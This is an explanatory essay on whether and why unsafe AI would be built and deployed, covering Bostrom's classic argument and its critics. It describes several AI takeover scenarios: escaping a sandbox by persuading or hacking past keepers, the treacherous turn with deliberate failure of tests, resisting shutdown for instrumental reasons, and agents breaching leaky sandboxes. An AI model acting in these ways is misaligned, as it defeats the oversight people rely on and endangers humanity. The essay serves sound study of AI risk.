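# Objections that made the case for AI catastrophe explain why unsafe systems would be built and deployed

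## What did the classic argument assume about building and releasing AI?

The case for AI catastrophe is the argument that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity, or take permanent control of its future, without anyone intending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, developed it in essays from the 2000s on. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set it out most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The classic argument is their version, up to and including that book. It concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals different from those their makers intended. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued mainly that a misaligned system would be disastrous if it were capable enough, and that giving a system the right goals is hard.

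From about 2017, critics argued that even if both claims are true, somebody still has to build the dangerous system, judge it fit for use and leave it running. Companies do not usually put a machine into service if they expect it to kill them. The dispute is about deployment, the move of a system out of development and testing into a position of real influence. Some of the most detailed critics worked on AI risk themselves and wanted to repair the argument rather than abandon it.

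### From a sudden jump to an agent nobody can stop

The classic argument begins with one system's abilities rising so fast that nobody has time to react. Researchers build a machine about as capable as a person. Because it runs on a computer, they can make it think faster by adding hardware. It can also do AI research, including on its own code, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. It soon surpasses every person and every other machine. Bostrom thought that one project would then probably hold a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world. He thought so even for a medium-paced rise, by which he meant one lasting months or years.

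The classic argument also assumed that the system would have a slightly wrong goal. Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, described the usual version, in which researchers give the finished system a simple objective and it pursues that objective in ways that violate everything the objective left out. In one of Bostrom's deliberately grotesque examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If it is forbidden to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

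A superintelligence would probably understand that nobody wanted this, but it could understand what people want without wanting it too. Bostrom relied here on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A superintelligence could care about human welfare or only about the decimal expansion of pi, and Bostrom thought the second kind would be much easier to build.

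Bostrom argued that even a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi could be dangerous, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek power and to avoid being switched off. More computers would let the machine compute more digits. People are a threat to it because they might unplug it, which would stop it from computing any. Bostrom also pointed out that people are made of atoms the machine could use for something else.

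Bostrom argued that a superintelligent program could overpower people with very little equipment, perhaps just a screen and one person willing to help. He retold a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It then uses money or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds better machines. Bostrom offered the details only as an illustration and warned readers not to fixate on them. He also hedged his conclusion, calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" and admitting that his reasoning had loose ends.

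The paperclip example combines all of this in one story. In Garfinkel's telling, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on the doorstep, with a slot for a goal. The owner writes "maximize paperclip production", puts it in the slot and lets the machine run. The machine works out that the best plan is to seize the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and by then nobody can stop it. The story is meant to illustrate the general claim that many innocent-looking goals become destructive when a sufficiently competent agent pursues them, and nobody offers it as a forecast.

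Still, the owner's behavior in the story is odd. The owner runs no trial and consults no lawyer or insurer, and nobody asks what the system might do. The story can leave all this out because it is about what happens after the system is switched on, which is a separate question from why anyone would switch it on.

### Hard to make safe, and in use anyway

The difficulty of building safe AI systems does not entail that people will deploy unsafe ones. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrated this with aircraft in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Even if engineers found it extremely hard to build planes that do not crash, the sky would not necessarily fill with crashing planes, because people could decline to fly in them.

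Getting from one to the other requires a further claim, the deployment premise, that some dangerously misaligned systems will be deployed. People who defend it usually rely on an incentive premise, that people will have strong reasons to build and deploy the kind of system that could be dangerous. Either premise could be true without the other. A strong incentive to use a technology can also be an incentive to make it safe, as with airlines, which spend heavily on preventing crashes because they want to keep flying. And even if almost everyone had good reason to hold back, one careless group could still release a dangerous system.

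Philosophers now tend to treat the building and deployment of unsafe AI as a separate step in the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might get it and whether catastrophe could follow. They ask separately whether people might build and deploy such systems anyway.

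Garfinkel found a similar gap in an earlier step of the argument, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's use of instrumental convergence. He described it in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Even if most possible goals would make a capable agent dangerous, we can infer little from that about the agents engineers will produce, because engineers do not pick designs at random. Garfinkel said that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, but it would be a mistake to predict open windows on that basis. A forecaster should ask whether the process that produces the technology favours benign designs.

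Release is part of that process, because a company that tests ten systems and ships the two that behave well is selecting for good behaviour, even if good behaviour is rare among possible minds. But this selection only removes faults that testers can see, and Bostrom discussed hidden faults at length.

### When building is already releasing

It is tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky and Bostrom simply forgot a premise. The sudden jump suggests a kinder reading.

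Suppose the jump happens inside a laboratory, and an interesting program that could not hurt anyone on Monday is a superintelligence by Friday, on the same machines, without anyone having decided to release it. If the system has an internet connection, it can start at once on something like the DNA plan. If it has none, Bostrom suggested, it could talk its keepers into letting it out or hack its way past the barriers. The builders never face the question of whether to deploy. They need only a reason to build, and ordinary scientific ambition is enough. The classic argument therefore didn't need to state a premise about deployment, because the jump already implied it.

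Other parts of the case depend on the same assumption. Tom Adamczewski traced three of them in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote at Bostrom's institute.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. To take over the world, a system has to be far ahead of other AI systems as well as of people, and under gradual progress it would have rivals and predecessors nearly as good as itself. The jump also rules out trial and error. Bostrom distinguished ordinary failures from "malignant" ones that end in existential catastrophe, and observed that there can be at most one malignant failure, since nobody is left to learn from it. If dangerous abilities arrive slowly, though, engineers may meet the same fault while it is still survivable. Adamczewski also listed the treacherous turn, Bostrom's name for an AI behaving well until it is strong enough to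 stop pretending. With gradual progress, weaker systems should try to deceive people earlier, do it badly and get caught.

If AI abilities grow over years, there will be a long period in which AI systems are useful and flawed but can still be stopped. A person or committee decides whether to release each system during that period, and anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why these decisions keep being wrong.

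### The brain in a box

Garfinkel's best-known objection is that the classic writers took for granted what he called the "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI yields useful but narrow products for years, such as self-driving cars or programs that read medical images, and the world changes little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that roughly matches human abilities in every area.

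In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel separated the abrupt arrival of human-level AI, after years in which little happened, from what the system might do next, which was to make itself vastly smarter. People had argued at length about that second step. They had mostly treated the uneventful years and abrupt arrival as background, and Garfinkel saw little reason to expect either.

Garfinkel sketched an alternative, "smooth expansion", in which AI systems take over more of people's tasks each year. Individual systems grow more general, work over longer periods and need less supervision. By the time a single system can do everything a person can, AI systems may already do most things better than people, and the new system arrives among many other powerful ones. People would probably have seen smaller failures by then, and institutions would have had some time to adjust. Garfinkel did not think this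 settled the matter, noting that people have seen climate change coming for decades and still do not handle it well enough.

Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump at under 10%. The estimate dates from around 2019, since he mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the interview was recorded about a year before it came out. It is a personal judgement with no model behind it. In the 2018 talk, he said that he was not a technical researcher and that he didn't mean any of his concerns to be decisive. He referred the audience to writing by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano for the detailed case against jumps. Both researchers took AI risk seriously but doubted this part of the argument.

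Someone who accepts the figure can still worry about the jump. One commenter on a summary of Adamczewski's essay suspected that many people moved by the older argument had never thought a jump probable, only likely enough to prepare for. That is a reasonable position when extinction is at stake. But it leaves a probability of more than nine-tenths that there is no jump and developers still have to decide whether to build and release a system. Read strictly, the classic argument doesn't explain why they would make the wrong decision in that case.

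The quiet lead-up to human-level AI has not happened. Companies have been selling increasingly general AI systems to the public for years, and these systems have had large effects without a single leap to human level. Progress might still become very fast at a later stage, even without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and criticizes the tendency to conflate them. The distinction matters for release because, if the dangerous period lasts six months, developers will still make decisions during it, but only a handful, in a hurry, and based on evidence from systems that the next version will soon replace.

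### What Bostrom wrote about release

Bostrom did say something about the deployment premise, which the kinder reading has so far treated as an unstated consequence of the jump. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), straight after drawing the catastrophic conclusion, he concedes: "It might seem incredible that a project would build or release an AI" without strong grounds for trusting it. In the next sentence he grants that it might also seem incredible that wider society would fail to shut such a project down in time. Those are the two most popular objections of the following decade, "nobody would be so stupid" and "we'd turn it off".

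He replied that there are many hazards along the way, and turned first to one of them, the treacherous turn. Developers worried about a new system will naturally keep it in a closed test environment, or sandbox, and release it only if it behaves well. But behaving well in the sandbox is a sensible strategy whether a system's goals are good or bad, since it can pursue them better outside. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weak evidence that its goals are good. The system might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose, to avoid alarming anyone before it is strong enough.

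Bostrom then described how a release could happen. Over some decades, AI systems come to drive trucks and trains and fly military drones. There are accidents, followed by inquiries and calls for regulation. As the systems get smarter, accidents become rarer, and people naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then starts to get good results with a general machine intelligence. Anyone who objects faces a long record of false alarms and a clear trend toward safety. Large industries have money in the technology, governments see it as important for competitiveness and security, and many scientists have built careers on the work that led up to it. The team has gone through some safety rituals, none of which slowed it down much, and the sandbox tests look as good as they could. The story in the book stops once the final step has been approved. A shorter version, Bostrom's *Nick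 Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, states that the researchers let the AI out of its sandbox.

Much of Bostrom's account of deployment is about incentives, which he outlines by describing vested interests and a sense that too much has gone into the work to stop now. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog that went through the book chapter by chapter, read the treacherous turn as Bostrom's answer to an obvious criticism of his case for doom. It is a strong answer to a critic who says that developers would test first, because in Bostrom's story they do, and the tests mislead them.

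The treacherous turn does less to explain why developers would release a system whose faults they can see, because it assumes that everyone acts in good faith on misleading evidence. If Adamczewski is right that the treacherous turn depends on a sudden jump in capability, this explanation is weakest when AI improves gradually, which is also when the question of release is most pressing. Under gradual progress, developers should already have seen less capable systems try to deceive them and fail.

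Bostrom also had material for that critic, but he put it six chapters later, in a discussion of collaboration between AI projects. He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. The fear alone is enough. The Allies built the atomic bomb as fast as they did because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. He expected at least a mild race to build superintelligence and thought a severe one was possible. In the worst case of a simple model he described, evenly matched teams spend nothing on safety.

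In a race, a team that knows its system is risky may launch it anyway because it expects a rival to launch something no safer the following month. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be deceived or stupid. Without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the premise that unsafe systems will be deployed needs a motive like this.

Yet Bostrom used the race to argue that AI projects should cooperate, not to fill the gap he had pointed to in chapter 8. His argument for cooperation was also connected to the jump. In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that many of the proposals in this part of the book assume that the last stretch of progress will come easily. A highly secretive international project, for instance, makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog.

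Bostrom's 2014 book contained the parts of an argument for why unsafe AI would be deployed. Some were in a paragraph and a story, and others were in a later chapter with a different purpose. He never combined them into a premise that critics could dispute or assign a probability to.

### Drift or repair

Once people began to doubt the jump, those who still worried about AI needed other reasons, and they found some. In 2018, Garfinkel had warned the effective altruism movement about "justification drift". The movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it had put a fair amount of both into AI risk. He said that when a community's interest in a topic stays constant while its reasons keep changing, it is like a check-engine light coming on. People may have settled on the conclusion first and been finding arguments for it since.

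A year later Adamczewski documented such a change. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed the jump but still treated misalignment as the source of the danger. They argued that if advanced AI spreads through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem, human values will slowly lose their influence over what happens. Other writers had moved from misalignment to deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated the people working on the problem.

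The deployment premise had been a by-product of the argument, but after this change the argument depended mostly on it. In the paperclip story, the machine does its damage because it suddenly escapes everyone's control. In Christiano and Grace's version, the damage comes from deployment itself, as thousands of firms and offices put systems to work that are not quite what they wanted.

Carlsmith replied to the charge of drift by saying that the core of the argument had stayed constant. That seems right for much of the case, which is still about capable agents with goals their makers did not intend, and the reasons almost any such agent would have to seek power. But the classic argument used a sudden jump in capability to explain how an unsafe system would get out of the laboratory, and a writer who gives up the jump needs another explanation. A constant core also doesn't disprove the charge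 of drift, because someone who had merely grown attached to the conclusion would keep the core too.

A fairer test is whether a change to one of the argument's premises, definitions or probabilities can be traced to an objection. Rewording an old claim does not count, and neither does a new argument for the old conclusion. Carlsmith's own report suits this test because it breaks the case into six premises, gives each a probability, and includes the deployment of misaligned systems in one of them.

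## Would anyone be foolish enough to build a dangerous AI?

In 2014 Bostrom conceded in passing that it might seem hard to believe anyone would build or release an AI they had no strong reason to trust. A few years later, two well-known scientists argued publicly that it is hard to believe. Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made it in a long online argument with other researchers in 2019.

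In *We're told to fear robots*, a book extract published in Popular Science, Pinker called stories like the one about the paperclip factory self-refuting. He argued that they depend on people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and on a machine that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. Pinker wrote that AI is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it in steps, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. Although someone can always imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer, his advice was not to build one.

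In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They argued that people expect clever machines to seize power because clever primates do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence helped our ancestors in the struggle for dominance. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

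LeCun posted the article on Facebook, starting an argument that a reader later copied out as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a machine needs no instinct for power, because even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that he understood the point but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world. An AI's objective is a formula that scores outcomes, he argued, and its designers can add terms that penalise harm. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without such safeguards, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding more later. Cars would also kill people if they had no brakes, he argued, but no one has a reason to build them that way.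 Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why anyone would build a coffee machine that does not share our values, even though it would be easy to do.

These remarks mix three claims: that nobody would want to build a dangerous AI, that nobody competent would build one by mistake, and that existing institutions would prevent one from being built. Each could be true while the others are false.

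### Nobody would want to

Pinker's view is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is nearly the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom used this idea to argue that a superintelligence might not care about people, and Pinker used it to argue that one need not care about power. Both conclusions follow. They disagree about instrumental convergence, the idea that power is a useful means to most goals. If that idea is right, someone could build a dangerous machine without wanting to, as in Russell's example of a robot whose owner just wants coffee.

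In the Facebook debate, LeCun replied that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, try to dominate anyone? His article with Zador makes the animal evidence look less clear. Male elephants, they wrote, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Dominance in that case is a means to mating, which is roughly what Russell was describing, though Zador and LeCun attribute it to testosterone. Animal behavior probably can't settle the question, since evolution shaped both animals' goals and their means of pursuing them.

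In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun accept that some people want dangerous machines. They list weapons among the real risks of AI, call their development almost certain, and imagine a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, but they reassure readers that the robots would remain under human command. A weapon that obeys its owner is not misaligned, so this scenario does not establish the deployment premise. Still, armed forces would be deliberately giving AI systems great destructive power, and the only remaining protection would be that the systems do what their makers intended.

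Pinker also doubted that anybody was trying to build a generally intelligent machine. He knew of no such project, and thought that one would be commercially dubious and that the concept was barely coherent. He was wrong even in 2018, when OpenAI and DeepMind were both openly pursuing general AI, and it has since become the declared aim of some of the world's most valuable companies. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker doubted that the AI systems of the day would get much better, and each time they did. Alexander chose these examples to argue against Pinker, but they bear on Pinker's claim that the catastrophe stories are self-refuting, because the stories require gifted builders and the builders have proved more gifted than Pinker expected.

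It is mostly true that people do not want a machine that will turn on them, but this is a weak objection because the classic argument never relied on people wanting one.

### Nobody competent would do it by mistake

LeCun's remark about stupidity is a better objection, and it concerns the competence of the people building AI. He agrees that a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but says that people able to build such a machine would not choose its goal that badly.

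Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, gave Rossi two reasons why someone might build a dangerous AI. The first was that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. The second was that people have strong social and economic motives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. The second reason is the incentive premise, but Mallah gave it only half a sentence of a Facebook comment, and nobody in the thread responded to it directly.

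Russell answered Rossi more bluntly that building machines that are not aligned with our values is "what we are doing, all the time." In what he called the standard model of AI, the designer writes down a fixed objective, assumes it is the right one, and builds a machine to pursue it. Russell mentioned photo-labelling software trained to make as few errors as possible, which treats a grossly insulting label as no worse than any other mistake. Pinker had supported his own view by quoting Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this as a description of AI, but Russell made clear in the debate that AI had not reached that point: "We need to change the way we do AI."

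Russell's main example was the software that decides which posts people see on social media. Suppose its objective is to maximise click-through, the share of posts that users click on. The software learns from billions of choices which posts get clicked and shows more like them. If misleading headlines get clicks, it spreads misleading headlines, though nobody asked for them. Russell added that a system which learns by trial and error will also learn to manipulate its users if that raises its score.

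LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured content that friends shared. Russell thought this proved his case. He argued that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that the system was not especially clever but was extremely powerful, since billions of people used it for hours a day. LeCun found this unremarkable. He argued that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so objectives have to be changeable, and people change them when bad effects appear.

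Russell is right that competent people can deploy a system with the wrong objective. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, and they gave a wrong objective to one of the most influential pieces of software in the world. But ranking posts by clicks must have looked harmless at the time, so the example is weak evidence about whether such people would deploy a system they believed to be dangerous.

LeCun can fairly say that the company noticed and changed course, but it did so after release. He would therefore be giving up the claim that nobody would deploy such a system and defending a different one, that somebody would correct it in time. That position may be sounder, but it holds only if the fault is visible and the system, like a news feed, doesn't resist correction.

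The comparison with cars has a similar weakness, as LeCun's own examples show. Later in the thread he admitted that there would be mistakes with AI, as with any new technology, and mentioned early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. Cars have always had brakes because drivers would notice immediately if they were missing. But a missing seat belt makes no difference on most journeys, and manufacturers sold cars without them for decades. If AI companies behave like car makers, they will fit the safeguards that customers would miss at once and be much less reliable about those that matter only in a rare disaster. One reader who reviewed the transcript changed their mind slightly in response to the objection, concluding that people would notice obvious failures of alignment and that most of the danger therefore lies in subtle ones.

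Very competent people also make very large mistakes, and testing does not always catch them in time. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recalled the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Like Pinker's engineers, the designers tested their machine before trusting it, but the test itself caused the harm. One bomb proves little about AI, and the world survived it, but the case counts against assuming that brilliant builders will not make elementary errors.

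### Institutions would prevent it

Even if some companies are careless, laws, regulators and public opinion might hold them back. Pinker made the fullest case for this in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He complained that people who prophesy technological doom write as if societies had no norms or institutions. Rich democracies have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but they haven't because their citizens would not accept it. In the twentieth century, governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology steadily safer. By Pinker's figures, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of that century.

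This is a fair criticism of the paperclip story. The cameras are a good example because they show societies declining to use a technology they already have. But the public had an obvious reason to resist being watched, whereas people are eager to pay for AI.

Pinker's accident figures also support the premise that people would deploy unsafe AI. A rate can fall by 99% only from a high starting point, and Pinker himself says that Western societies around 1900 tolerated shocking rates of mutilation and death. They put dangerous machines into factories, homes and streets, counted the casualties, and improved the machines. This is good evidence that institutions can make a technology safe in the long run, if they survive the accidents they learn from. But people used the unsafe versions for decades first.

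LeCun also argued that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia, by teaching children and passing laws, and that it even manages corporations and governments, which are in some ways superhuman. He said AI should be easier because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He conceded that control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI. He added that threats to human existence have to be explicitly designed as such.

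Russell asked about climate change, which many people consider close to an existential threat and which nobody designed. He said that fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that defeated the rest of humanity in practice, though it did not win the academic argument. Pinker would dispute how bad the outcome is, since he regards climate change as serious but solvable. Even so, the example shows that an industry with a lot of money at stake can delay regulation long after the danger is known.

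Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, acted as a moderator in the debate and agreed with LeCun on many points. He thought it reasonable to hope that researchers would solve the alignment problem, but he raised two worries that neither LeCun nor Zador resolved. Humans easily do stupid things, he said, and he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. He also suggested that the two sides might differ over how much certainty was enough, with LeCun and Zador satisfied by a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell not.

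Bengio offered the figure as an illustration, not an estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, which no regulator would accept from an airliner or a drug. The two worries also make each other worse. Suppose each project independently has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all of them avoid it is about 90% with a hundred projects and about 37% with a thousand. Real projects copy each other's methods and mistakes, so their chances would not be independent, but more projects would still mean more risk. An institution that restrains nearly everybody may not be enough if one failure is fatal. LeCun would answer that one failure need not be fatal, because other machines could contain it.

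Few researchers seem to be as confident as 99.9%. In 2018 Pinker wrote that most AI experts were not seriously worried about the risk. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher, which is at least a hundred times the risk in Bengio's illustration. These estimates are guesses, and expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting. But anyone who relies on AI researchers' good sense has to take their views into account. Bengio himself has become far more alarmed, as the headline of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) shows.

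### LeCun and Pinker in 2026

LeCun has left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and now runs a start-up called AMI Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he was sure that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, and that "we will still be their boss." In October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), he argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

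The important words there are "with proper safety standards". Two weeks earlier, LeCun had described AI companies' actual standards in a *Fortune* interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The interview asked him about a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and horribly designed, and many AI labs have no fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

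In 2019 LeCun said that people would have to be incompetent to build a powerful machine without proper safeguards. By his own account, some of the leading companies have now been incompetent in this way. He can therefore no longer assume that the builders will be competent, though he can still argue that the incidents were minor, that today's systems are not capable enough to threaten anyone, and that standards will improve before it matters.

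Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and another prominent sceptic, has undermined the same assumption, probably without meaning to. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and dismisses the young employees of AI companies who warn about extinction. He says many of them are not really engineers and have never worked at large companies that develop real products with discipline. That may be a reason to discount their warnings, but they work for the companies that build the most capable systems, and Pinker's argument depends on those companies being full of disciplined engineers.

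In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most AI catastrophe scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip machine. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary on the quarrel, observes that both Pinker and Alexander still consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

Pinker's later essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a newer scenario, the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", brings the world prosperity, and later exterminates humanity. Whatever the story's other faults, its developers check the AI and are misled by the result, unlike the morons in Pinker's 2018 argument, who hand over the universe without a test. Pinker has other reasons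 for disbelief. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That argument concerns how powerful an AI could become, not whether people would refuse to release a dangerous one.

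## Why build agents when tools would do?

Pinker and LeCun doubted that competent people would give a powerful machine dangerous goals. Other critics asked why the machine needed goals of its own. The AI in the paperclip story is an agent, meaning it makes plans and carries them out to achieve an objective. If people could get the same benefits from software that only answers questions or does limited jobs, they would not need to build the dangerous kind of system, and the incentive premise would lose much of its support.

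Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal in 2011 to build tools instead of agents. Gwern Branwen quoted it at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) in order to argue against it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out several routes, scores them for distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out, and that a program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anybody.

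### A world of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, turned this idea into a general picture of advanced AI. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Bostrom's institute, describes AI systems by the tasks they perform, such as translating a document or steering a car. Drexler called these tasks services. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so he expected AI to gradually automate it, including the work of creating new AI services. Once people can order a new service for almost any task, the services together provide general intelligence for all practical purposes, and no single program needs to have it. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

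Translation was his example of a safe service. A superhuman translator might know a lot about psychology, chemistry and history, because that knowledge helps with difficult passages. But its task ends once it has turned one text into another. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, training penalizes any computation it uses for anything else.

Drexler expected people to build many useful agents with stable, limited jobs. He questioned the need for a more ambitious kind of agent, a single opaque system that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world at large. Some people thought that AI capable of improving AI would almost inevitably become such an agent. Drexler replied that one system can develop better components for others without rewriting itself. Others thought that such an agent would be too valuable not to build. He replied that customers want the services, and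 that a large enough collection of services could provide everything the agent could.

Drexler also expected people to keep the big decisions for themselves. Missiles and trading programs have to react faster than a person can, so competition will push people to hand control of them to machines. Strategic decisions are slower, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer its owner a list of excellent options. Drexler thought senior decision-makers would want to keep choosing.

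Drexler conceded that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that so many people dream of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that somebody will probably build it unless others actively prevent them. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He thought that people who build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be an especially difficult problem, but he hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent services to defend itself with. His proposal therefore challenges the incentive premise, but it is a much weaker challenge to the deployment premise.

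In his slides for a January workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler described his account as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If people build general agents after all, the description is wrong, but the advice to build services may still be good.

### Does intelligence require goals?

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked in a series of posts in 2018 and 2019 whether a superintelligent system has to pursue goals at all. Many people thought mathematics had proved that it does. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can sell it the same three swaps over and over, taking money each time. Certain theorems show that an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. A superintelligence would presumably avoid these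 losses, so it seemed to follow that it would maximise utility and have the usual reasons to seek power.

Shah thought the theorems showed much less than this. Anyone can describe any behaviour as maximising some quantity, if they choose the quantity to fit. A reader of one post suggested that even a rock maximises the extent to which its molecules stay together. That description gives no reason to expect the rock to seek power.

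*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) concludes that a superintelligent system need not have goals but probably would by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. If systems have goals because people build them that way, and not because mathematics forces goals on every capable system, then getting the goals right may not be the only safe course, since people could build something else. Shah pointed out that users have goals, but this only requires the user and the AI to pursue them together. A user might, for example, tell the AI each morning what to do that day. He did not claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful system could do a lot of harm in a day.

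Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied under the post that goal-directed agents give efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to be both safe and efficient, and competition might eventually make them resemble agents. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. He admitted that people might build one anyway, because they underestimated the danger or were in a race, but he hoped that researchers could convince everyone who mattered. That requires more than Drexler's argument, in which people choose services because they work as well as agents.

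### The person as the slowest part

Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had already argued that tools would not work just as well. A tool needs a person to act on its advice, and as the tool gets faster, the person takes up a growing share of the time. Branwen used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up the machine's part can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast, because the person's part still takes as long as before. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed, while a competitor who removes the overseer doesn't have that limit.

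People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen argued that customers ultimately want the result, and would rather be at their destination than have good advice about how to drive there.

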